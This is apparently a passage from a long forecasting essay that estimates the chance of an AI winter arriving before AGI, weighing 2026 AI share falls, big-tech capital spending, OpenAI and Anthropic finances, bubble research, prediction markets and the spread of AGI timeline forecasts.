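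Recessions are more common but have rarely, if ever, helped to cause AI winters. The United States has had ten since 1956. The recession of 1973–75 coincided with the cuts of the 1970s, but the second winter had been under way for about three years when the next recession began. So at most one of the ten helped to start a winter. The rate might be higher in the future, because AI now depends on private investors, who withdraw faster than government agencies in a downturn.

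A serious accident could increase or reduce AI funding. The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses and investigations, but companies kept building data centres. But if an AI disaster killed many people, governments might ban the most capable systems, or they might spend more on AI to defend against other people's systems. No AI accident of that size has happened, so there is no precedent from which to estimate the chances.

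### How progress and funding can separate

A stall in technical progress would not necessarily cause an AI winter, because existing models still have many potential customers. According to The Week, a quarter of US businesses used AI in October 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. Even if models stopped improving, the other three-quarters could still adopt them, and companies could spend years learning to use what they had bought. The governance researcher made a similar argument in 2023, citing self-driving cars, where expectations had collapsed but investment, as far as the researcher could tell, had not.

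The self-driving example now counts against the researcher's argument. The 85% fall in funding for self-driving companies was already under way when the researcher wrote, and investors did leave when the technology disappointed them. Their return by 2026 suggests that a stall may bring a short, deep fall in investment rather than the long plateau the researcher expected. Whether such a fall counts as a winter depends on the definition, and the model question's two-year rule would include some of these falls.

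Progress does not guarantee funding either. AI companies' shares fell steeply in the same weeks that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The second AI winter began only a year after the 1986 breakthrough in training neural networks. Investors need a return within a few years, and a scientific advance may take longer to earn one. In the comments on *the prospect of an ai winter*, the governance researcher accepted that investment could halve and that AI could still transform the economy within five years.

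### How far to move the forecast

The two-world forecast of 23% assumed a 40% chance of slow progress. If a forecaster judges the evidence of late 2026, chiefly the proofs and the steady benchmark trends, to be twice as likely under fast progress as under slow, the chance of slow progress falls to 25% and the forecast to 16%. If the forecaster then judges Naam's workplace data to be 1.5 times as likely under slow progress as under fast, the chance of slow progress rises to 33% and the forecast to 20%. The table gives this adjustment and three others, all based on judgement.

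| Cause | Assumption | Change to the 23% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Technical stall | The chance of slow progress falls from 40% to between 25% and 33% | Down 3 to 7 points |
| Shortage of power or chips | AGI hazard falls by a tenth | Up 1 point |
| Chosen pause | One chance in five of a three-year pause | Up 1 to 4 points |
| War over Taiwan | Adds 0.005 a year to the winter hazard | Up 3 points, or almost nothing if a winter requires a loss of interest |

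The table has no row for recessions because the historical hazard already includes their effects, and none for accidents because they would act mainly by causing a pause. Together the four changes move the forecast to between 18% and 28%, so they largely cancel out. A forecaster persuaded by LeCun would end up much higher, at about 37% before the other changes if they gave the slow world a 70% chance.

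Forecasters should count each piece of evidence only once. Someone who has already moved their AGI forecast to an earlier date because of the Riemann proof should not also use the proof to lower their estimate of the chance of slow progress.

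## Adjusting for the state of AI investment

By early December 2026, shares of several AI companies had fallen by about half or more, while the largest buyers of AI chips were spending more than ever. Share prices and spending can diverge because prices depend on expected profits, while this year's spending follows plans that companies made months or years ago. A fall in share prices makes an AI winter more likely only if it leads companies and investors to put less money into AI.

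### The fall in AI shares since October

The American stock market peaked on 6 October. One of the steepest falls came a month later, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a 4.4% drop in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 20 November the index was 11.6% below its peak, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis relayed by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026). It then regained some of the loss. *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (La Nación, 2026) gives a close of 7,297 on 4 December, about 7% below the peak but 6.6% up on the year.

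Shares in companies that build or equip data centres fell much further. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), a column from 1 December, put Oracle's shares 70% below their peak of a little over a year earlier, and an index of semiconductor companies down 45%. Shares in CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, more than quadrupled after it went public in 2025, then lost the entire gain. They fell another 12% on 4 December after news of weak sales at OpenAI, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

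Nvidia's fall is harder to interpret because part of it had nothing to do with demand for chips. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November amid reports of extramarital affairs, one of them allegedly with a businesswoman whom US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. ITWeb's *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia CEO* notes that the espionage allegations have not been independently verified and that China rejects them. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November, days after its chair had said it did not intend to. The shares rose 31.5% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value, and fell on the next two days.

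Reports differ on how far Nvidia has fallen mainly because they describe different days. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* gives a high of $243.37 and a low of $124.50 on 20 November, a fall of 49%. During trading on 4 December, the shares were about 43% below the high. A decision about one man's job moved Nvidia's share price by almost a third, so Oracle and CoreWeave are probably better guides to what investors think of AI spending.

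Some of the other causes also lie outside AI. The war with Iran has pushed up fuel prices, inflation is high, and the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, has been raising interest rates. The US government pays about 5% a year to borrow for ten years. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay now for profits they expect much later, which is when AI companies expect to make most of theirs.

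James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal suggests that only a "mini-bubble" has burst, in data centres and their chips. Amazon, Meta and Google earn most of their income elsewhere and have held up. In *AI Bubble Update*, the economist Jared Bernstein says Mackintosh may be right, but that the burst could also be an early sign of a much bigger collapse. An earlier fall in Nvidia's shares is evidence for the milder view. They lost about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out and the boom began.

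### Anthropic's flotation

During the sell-off, Anthropic held the largest flotation on record. The sale of 980 million shares at $83 each raised $81.3 billion, and trading began on 19 November. Nearly all of the money went to the company, because only about 24 million of the shares came from existing owners, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) estimates that Anthropic now has about $230 billion in cash.

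Reports put Anthropic's value that day at from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives enough detail to reconcile them. The lower figure is the closing price, about $97, times the number of existing shares. Adding shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees, raises it to $1.8 trillion, and using the day's highest price instead of the close raises it to about $2 trillion.

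The flotation is good evidence that investors will still finance a leading AI company, since about half of the institutions that applied for shares got none. But investors had become more cautious about the price. In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, and after the market fell on 5 November they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. The $26 billion is weaker evidence than the flotation because it came from companies that supply Anthropic with chips and computing power, and so gain when it spends.

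The shares then dropped below $83 on 24 November. By 3 December they were 45% above that price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic keeps the money it raised regardless of later changes in its share price.

### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on data centres. Their combined capital expenditure passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiled the figures from the companies' quarterly results. They had spent over $515 billion that year by the end of September, and their full-year plans imply roughly another $205 to $225 billion in the fourth quarter.

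| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Between July and October, only Microsoft lowered its plan, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion next year, unless companies agree to slow AI development.

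These statements date from October, before the worst of the sell-off, and the companies can change their plans more easily than their contracts. Google alone has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and has signed leases and similar obligations worth another $152 billion.

This spending has strained the four companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Raising capital expenditure from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion, more than four times their free cash flow over the past year. That money would have to come from higher profits or borrowing.

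Companies are already borrowing heavily to fund AI. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, cites a Morgan Stanley projection that companies worldwide will issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Some of the spending doesn't appear as capital expenditure in the companies' own accounts. Meta, for example, has agreed to pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then rent. Other investors are covering the remaining $33 billion or so. A forecaster who watches only capital expenditure would miss a collapse in this kind of finance until it delayed construction.

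### Revenue and losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

The spending will pay off only if customers buy enough AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest developers that sell mainly AI, so their financial accounts are the most direct evidence of demand.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | About 50% | 47% |
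| Profit | Steep operating losses | Smaller losses |
| Cash | More than $130 billion at the end of September | About $230 billion after the flotation |
| Computing commitments or plans | About $750 billion by 2030 | About $900 billion by 2045 |

Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, according to the company's filing with the US regulator. About $14 billion of the 2026 revenue went to infrastructure and computing power.

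OpenAI was also growing quickly until September, when its annualised revenue reached $50 billion. This figure adds subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it can exceed four times a quarter's revenue. At the end of November it was still $50 billion, nearly 20% below what the company had expected for the quarter. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2. Axios had reported a figure near $70 billion in late September, but The Paypers gives $70 billion as OpenAI's own projection for the end of 2026, so Axios may have mistaken a projection for a result.

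Two flat months at one company do not prove that demand for AI has stalled, since customers could have moved to Anthropic. Anthropic's figures for October and November would help settle this, but it hasn't published them.

OpenAI's commitments are a more serious problem than its two slow months. If it had to pay the $750 billion in equal parts from 2027 to 2030, it would owe nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. The cash it held in September would last about eight months. OpenAI can meet its commitments only by growing very fast, raising large sums every year, or persuading its suppliers to accept less. Anthropic's $900 billion, spread over 19 years, comes to $47 billion a year, less than it now earns.

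The two companies' combined quarterly revenue of $27 billion is about an eighth of what the four largest spenders invested in the same quarter. The comparison is unfair to the spenders, whose data centres also serve advertisers, shoppers and thousands of other business customers. But the gap is also wide over longer periods. Fakti.bg relays an Axios report that technology companies could invest up to $7 trillion in infrastructure by 2030, while forecasts of the resulting revenue reach at most $3.6 trillion.

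### How a fall in share prices becomes a cut in funding

A crash first makes capital more expensive. A company whose share price has fallen by three-quarters must issue four times as many new shares to raise the same sum, and existing owners may refuse. Lenders also worry more, because there is less equity to absorb losses if the company fails. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%. A data centre financed at that rate has to earn 16% of its cost every year just to pay the interest. Minevich cites a Reuters estimate of nearly 63% for the chance that CoreWeave will default within five years, which implies a constant hazard of about 0.2 a year.

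Companies that cannot raise money on acceptable terms then postpone or cancel their data centres, and chipmakers, builders and power companies lose orders. This may do more damage in AI than in most industries because suppliers have been financing their customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio that a developer is building for OpenAI, and has promised to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. If OpenAI or CoreWeave got into trouble, Nvidia would have to pay out just as its own sales were falling. Nvidia's condition is also less certain than it was. *Stock Market Midday, Dec. 4* (finanzen.at, 2026) lists two Financial Times headlines, one about a delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing and one about "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting.

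Finally, start-ups find it harder to get funding. Venture capital funds recover their money by selling start-ups or floating them on the stock market, and they tend to wait when share prices are low, which leaves them less to invest. Suppliers that are losing money also stop investing. Minevich reports that, on one tracker's figures, global AI funding was $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153 billion in the second and $103 billion in the third. But this decline happened before the sell-off, so falling share prices cannot have caused it. A few very large deals can also cause big swings in the quarterly totals.

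Expectations of lower AI investment may also cause share prices to fall. Kyle Rodda, an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, thinks this happened in October and November, when investors feared that weak AI revenue would lead to a pullback in investment. If he is right, the sell-off reflects investors' forecast of lower spending, and a forecaster who counts weak revenue and falling shares as two separate warnings would be double-counting.

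This chain of events can stop at several points. The largest companies still earn enough from their older businesses to keep building when smaller ones can't, although they have less spare cash than a year ago. They can also buy a failed competitor's chips and buildings at a discount, which keeps the computers in use even though the competitor's lenders lose money. Minevich expects a wave of distressed data centre projects between 2028 and 2031, with survival depending on cheap power and reliable customers.

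Investors can also move money to stronger developers without investing less in AI overall. OpenAI cut its latest funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, in the same autumn that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion.

In many past slumps, central banks helped by cutting interest rates, but that is less likely now. Prices in the US rose 3.8% in the year to October, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December. A bad enough recession would change this. On 4 December, new figures showed that American employers had cut 6,000 more jobs in November than they added, and traders immediately began to expect smaller rate rises.

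### What happened after other industries boomed

The Nobel-winning economist Eugene Fama has argued that nobody has found a statistical way to identify bubbles. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this on US industries from 1926 to 2014. It examined industries whose shares had more than doubled in two years and beaten the market by more than 100 percentage points. CXO Advisory's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns* (2024) lists another condition, a rise of at least 50% over five years, which excludes industries that were only recovering from a slump. The paper defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

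They found 40 such booms, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that 21 ended in a crash. Steeper booms crashed more often. Of the 15 industries that had beaten the market by 150 percentage points or more, 12 crashed, compared with about a fifth of those that had beaten it by 50. Even so, Fama was partly right, because booming industries did no worse than the market on average over the next two years. Those that kept rising made up for those that crashed. Health shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

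The figure of 12 out of 15 comes from a small sample. A 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 96%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the industries boomed and crashed together, for example in the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues found similar results for industries abroad, which makes a fluke less likely.

They also found that some features of a boom helped predict a crash, including volatile prices, heavy trading and the sale of many new shares. The AI boom has had all three. Investors traded $86 billion of Anthropic's shares on their first day, more than the company had just sold in its offering.

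In late 2026, though, the study is less useful for forecasting AI than it would have been a year earlier, because semiconductor shares have already fallen by 45% and the crash it might have predicted has happened. A forecaster now needs to know how often a crash in an industry's shares leads investment in it to halve. Greenwood and colleagues did not set out to measure that, so their results cannot justify a 50% or 80% chance of an AI winter.

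### The 97% bubble index

*Crying Wolf*, a 2026 working paper by academics at Cambridge University and London Business School, uses press coverage to estimate the probability that the stock market is in a bubble. They had large language models read 795,964 *Economist* articles from 1843 to 2013, and compared the articles with 22 historical bubbles in ten countries. Five features of the coverage were especially informative, including warnings from regulators, worries about high prices and descriptions of euphoria. The resulting index put the probability that the US market was in a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%, higher than at the dot-com peak in 2000.

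The 97% comes from only one of the academics' models. newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on the paper, says that two others gave about 40%. It also says that the index is higher in a random bubble month than in a random normal month 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the dot-com bubble the figure was 94%, so the index works best on the kind of boom that AI most resembles.

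The paper's title refers to false alarms. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but one followed only 5.7% of the time. Unusually intense warnings did tend to precede lower returns, particularly on technology shares, though often by months or years. The paper also acknowledges that language models have already learned some financial history. A model trained on accounts of the 1929 crash may detect warnings in a 1928 article that a reader at the time would have missed.

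Other research gives more reason to be unsure about the timing. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* describes Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood's study of American shares that soared and then lost at least half their value. A quarter of them took more than a year to fall that far from their peak. Press talk of a bubble in Yahoo's shares peaked about a year before the shares did, and had halved by the time they crashed.

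A forecaster in December 2026 gains little from the index, because it gives the probability of a bubble in September and share prices have since fallen.

### What halving the spending would leave

AI investment has grown so fast that halving it would undo only a year or two of growth. Half of the $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 is $365 billion. Tom's Hardware, using figures compiled by the Financial Times, put their total for 2025 at $410 billion, and Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024. After a halving, the four would spend 11% less than in 2025 and about one and a half times as much as in 2024. Few people would have called that level of spending a winter. The companies would have to cut spending by two-thirds to return to the 2024 level. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, half of that would still be more than they spent in 2025.

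Computing power would probably continue to grow. Google spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If the other three do the same, they have bought about $900 billion of such equipment since the start of 2024, and replacing a sixth of it each year would cost $150 billion. An annual budget of $365 billion would include about $237 billion for equipment, leaving $87 billion for expansion after replacements, and each dollar would buy better chips than before. The real margin may be smaller because the estimate ignores older equipment and chips that become obsolete early.

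Corporate investment, the total that has to halve in the model question, could halve more easily. On the tracker's figures, AI funding would reach about $600 billion in 2026 if the fourth quarter matched the third. If every quarter of 2027 also matched it, that year's total would be $413 billion, a fall of 31%. The fall would be 46% if the 2026 total also included the flotations of Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that raised $85.7 billion in June, and no flotation in 2027 was nearly as large. An investment total could therefore nearly halve because 2026 was exceptional, even if investors lost no more confidence after the third quarter.

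In that case, the model question's rule on capital expenditure would decide the answer. All indications from October are that the four largest spenders will invest more in 2027 than in 2026. Unless they reverse their plans, a winter by the model question's definition cannot begin before 2028. It would also require their spending to fall to the 2026 level or lower and stay there through 2029, which would be a cut of at least 27% from $1 trillion.

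### The telecoms precedent

The closest precedent may be the telecoms industry, which laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed then. After 2000 telecoms companies cut their investment steeply, and in 2002 two of the most ambitious builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt. But the number of people using the internet worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. Minevich expects something similar for AI, with real demand but losses for many of those who paid for the early construction. If he is right, the dot-com objection to defining a winter by investment will also apply to AI.

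The telecoms precedent is imperfect in two ways. Fibre lasts for decades, so later companies could buy unused cable cheaply and use it for years. AI servers last about six years. If they stood idle for three, they would lose much of their value, and a slump would leave less behind for the recovery. But companies that keep selling AI have to keep buying servers, which sets a minimum on their spending that the telecoms companies didn't have.

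The telecoms and AI build-outs also differ in who funds them. Many telecoms builders depended on borrowed money and had no other large business. CoreWeave and similar developers are in much the same position, but a large part of AI spending comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have other large businesses and depend less on borrowing. Because these four companies' debts are growing, they resemble the telecoms builders more than they did in 2025.

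### The chance of a winter by the end of 2028

The historical winter hazard of 0.029 a year gives a 6% chance that a winter begins within two years. A forecaster can estimate the present chance from the two conditions in the model question. Suppose the four companies have a 25% chance of cutting their spending to the 2026 level or below by 2028 and keeping it there through 2029. Suppose also that, if they do, corporate investment has a 40% chance of staying at least 50% below its peak in both years. The chance of a winter beginning by the end of 2028 is then 10%. Both inputs are judgements. The 25% allows for a default by OpenAI and for lenders losing patience, and the 40% is well above the figure for a normal year because the total for 2026 is so high.

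A 10% chance over two years is a hazard of 0.053 a year. The table shows the example with a fast world and a slow one under this hazard and two alternatives, assuming that the hazards return to their earlier values after 2028.

| Chance that a winter begins by the end of 2028 | Winter hazard until then | Chance that a winter comes before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards as in the original example | 0.009 (fast world), 0.029 (slow world) | 23% |
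| 5% | 0.026 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.053 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.112 | 35% |

The state of AI investment therefore adds about five percentage points to the forecast, raising it from 18–28% after the technical adjustments to roughly 23–33%. Most of the increase comes from the fast world, where AGI usually arrives within a few years, so a winter has to come soon to come first. In that world, the chance of a winter before AGI more than doubles, from 5% to 12%.

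Someone who expects OpenAI to default on its commitments, and its suppliers to fail with it, could reasonably choose 20%. One who has already raised the chance of slow progress because AI is earning less than companies hoped should choose less than 10%, since that disappointment also explains much of the sell-off.

The next important evidence should come in late January or early February 2027, when the four companies report results and say more about their plans for the year. Suppose the chance that they announce lower spending than in 2026 is 35% if a winter is coming by 2028 and 7% if it isn't. Such an announcement would multiply the odds of a winter by five, raising its probability from 10% to 36%. If they confirm an increase, the probability would fall only to about 7%, because companies often keep expanding until shortly before a slump.

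## Finding the aggregated forecasts and checking their record

A forecaster who has reached an estimate of 23–33% from the history, the technology and the money can now look for aggregated forecasts to compare it with. No large forecasting site seems to have a question on whether an AI winter will begin before AGI. The sites do have questions about bubbles, investment, revenue and the date of AGI, each of which bears on only part of the estimate.

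### What crowds have said about winters and crashes

The November 2020 list included the question, and readers voted through a tool embedded in the post. The comments survive, but the vote totals seem to be lost. The 70% is therefore one person's forecast, with no known crowd average to compare it with.

The closest later question is on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In September 2024, Manifold's *Will one of these AI researchers claim we're in an AI winter before 2028?* stood at 42%, and a version with a 2030 deadline stood at 65%. These probabilities imply a hazard of 0.17 to 0.20 a year, six or seven times the historical rate of winters. But this event can happen much more easily than a winter, because it only takes one researcher on the list claiming there is a winter during a bad year.

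Polymarket, where people bet real money, has a market called *AI bubble burst by...?* that resolves Yes only when three of its listed conditions hold. One condition is that shares in a supplier such as ASML, Broadcom or Super Micro close 50% below their all-time high. Two earlier deadlines passed without a burst. The price for the end of 2026 was 10% in May, and CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) recorded 20.4% on 16 June. The market had only about $15,000 of liquidity, so a few traders could have caused the rise. Both prices predate the autumn sell-off, which brought the share-price condition much closer to being met while the four largest spenders were raising their budgets.

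Manifold's question *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* depends on whether economists generally agree that markets significantly overvalued AI companies at some point this decade. It stood at 65% in April 2026. One commenter thought the chance was 15% or less but did not want to tie up their funds for five years. At April's price, someone with that belief could expect to more than double their stake by betting on No. If a return that large doesn't persuade people to bet, the price of a long-running market can stay wrong for years.

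Two forum members, Remmelt and Marcus (not the sceptic Gary Marcus), bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000, so he would break even if a crash had a one-in-six chance. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he later lowered his estimate to about one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. The bet defined a crash as two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Both AI companies now earn many times those amounts, so Remmelt has in effect lost. The thresholds were so low that he could have lost even if AI investment had halved.

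Kalshi, an American exchange, lists contracts on the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip. In June 2026 the Miami Herald reported that some Kalshi traders were betting that the price of Nvidia's flagship chip had peaked. Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, a review of market data from August, found that the rental price implied by the H100 contracts had risen from about $1.70 an hour in March to about $2.75, and concluded that "no market prices a collapse". Rental prices are a useful sign of demand for computing power, but they can also fall because better chips come out.

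### Forecasts of investment

The model question depends on corporate investment in AI. Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022) collects crowd forecasts of the worldwide total for several years up to 2122. According to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2025), the underlying figures cover deals involving privately held AI companies. They leave out what companies such as Google spend on their own data centres.

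In November 2025, a list of related questions beside Anthony's AI winter index showed median forecasts for AI investment of $634 billion in 2025 and $1.91 trillion in 2032, which implies growth of 17% a year. But a crowd that gave a winter a 25% chance could still have a median of $1.91 trillion, because a median does not depend on how bad the worst quarter of outcomes would be. Investment could also halve in 2028 and recover by 2032. To compare this crowd's view with a winter forecast, we would need its probability that investment stays below half its peak for two years, and nobody has asked for that.

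Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* summarises the reasoning of about 20 professional forecasters, chosen from the most accurate 2% on the site. They disagreed about AI investment in 2023, partly because of the economy, but expected it to be much higher by 2032. Some expected growth to slow eventually. They were more worried about how to define an AI company, since almost any firm might count as one by 2052. The summary of their views on investment doesn't discuss an AI winter.

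Other questions about money have very few forecasters. Only two people had answered Metaculus' *What will be the total disclosed VC funding levels globally invested* (2025), which is about how much venture capital AI start-ups will raise in 2029. Together they gave an 82% chance of more than $950 billion. In June 2026, nine Metaculus forecasters gave a 70% chance that the top two AI companies would have combined annualized revenue above $1 trillion in 2030.

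| Event or quantity | Forecasters or traders | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period people call an AI winter, before AGI | Unknown | November 2020 | Totals lost |
| A listed researcher claims there is a winter, before 2028 | Unknown | September 2024 | 42% |
| AI bubble bursts by the end of 2026 | 235 | June 2026 | 20% |
| Economists agree that AI companies were overvalued, before 2030 | 91 | April 2026 | 65% |
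| Investment in AI companies in 2032 | 74 | November 2025 | $1.91 trillion |
| Top two AI companies' revenue above $1 trillion a year in 2030 | 9 | June 2026 | 70% |

None of these can replace a forecast of a winter before AGI. The 20% forecast looks closest, but it covered about six months and depended partly on share prices.

### Why the dates for AGI differ by almost two decades

The crowds that forecast AGI, the other half of the race formula, are much larger. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general AI system. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have exceptionally good forecasting records.

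| Crowd | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | One system passes four tests | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
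| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Definitions explain part of the gap, because the institute's standard is much more demanding than the Metaculus tests. Wording can also affect forecasts even when two definitions should give similar dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers gave a median date of 2047 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording.

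The choice of respondents matters too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey by the website AI Digest that used almost the same definition as the 2047 question. Half of its 421 respondents expected such machines by 2030. They had mostly found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that the machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. AI advanced in the year or so between the surveys, but that alone can hardly explain a 17-year difference. People who follow a newsletter about rapid AI progress probably expect faster progress than the average AI researcher does.

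Some dates are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the experts' median of 2050 assumes that it does. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%. Over 24 years, this implies a hazard of 0.021 a year and an unconditional median in the late 2050s. With the historical winter hazard of 0.029 a year, the chance that a winter comes before AGI is 58%. Treating 2050 as the unconditional median would give 50%.

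AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of them may have taken this to rule out a severe AI winter. Their dates would then suit the race formula better, because it needs the hazard of AGI without a winter. The Metaculus question has no such condition. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* describes a March 2026 copy of the question, which lists a collapse in AI funding among the factors that could affect the date.

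The last reason is that the institute surveyed its panel in the spring, when the Metaculus median was still around the turn of 2033. A panel surveyed in October might also have given earlier dates.

For weakly general AI, Metaculus shows the middle half of the crowd's distribution of arrival dates, and in October that range began on 23 September 2026, a month in the past. So the crowd gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared, though the question was still open. The forecast date therefore reflects the problems with lists of tests as well as progress in AI.

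### How far the Metaculus dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Years until the first general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 18 |
| March 2023 | About 2025 | About 2033 | 10 |
| Early 2025 | | Mid-2030 | 5 |
| December 2025 | | May 2033 | 7 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | 6 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 7 |
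| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 4 |

The 2023 dates come from *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, and the next two from Ånestrand and Manifold (2025). The median forecast for the first general AI system moved about ten years earlier between 2022 and early 2025, then almost three years later by the end of 2025, and was back at 2030 by October 2026. The move to a later date in 2025 coincided with the disappointment over GPT-5 and the talk of an AI winter that autumn.

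These reversals aren't necessarily mistakes, because if a crowd's forecast kept moving in the same direction, people could predict its next move, and the crowd should already have made it. But the changes are large enough to matter to anyone who relies on the latest figure. At a winter hazard of 0.029, the race formula gives an 18% chance of a winter coming before AGI using the early 2025 median, 24% using the December 2025 median, and 14% using the October 2026 median.

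The crowd has also predicted a date that was too early. In March 2023 it expected weakly general AI in about two years, but the question was still unresolved three and a half years later.

### The record on AI progress

Most of the documented errors are in the other direction, with forecasts underestimating progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to forecast scores on AI benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best model scored about 50%.

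The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier for its AGI forecasts, gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress.

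The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
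| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four failures are a reason to discount the superforecasters' AGI forecasts from the same tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and about 20% by 2050. The failures were not independent, though, since one unexpectedly fast advance in language models could have caused all four.

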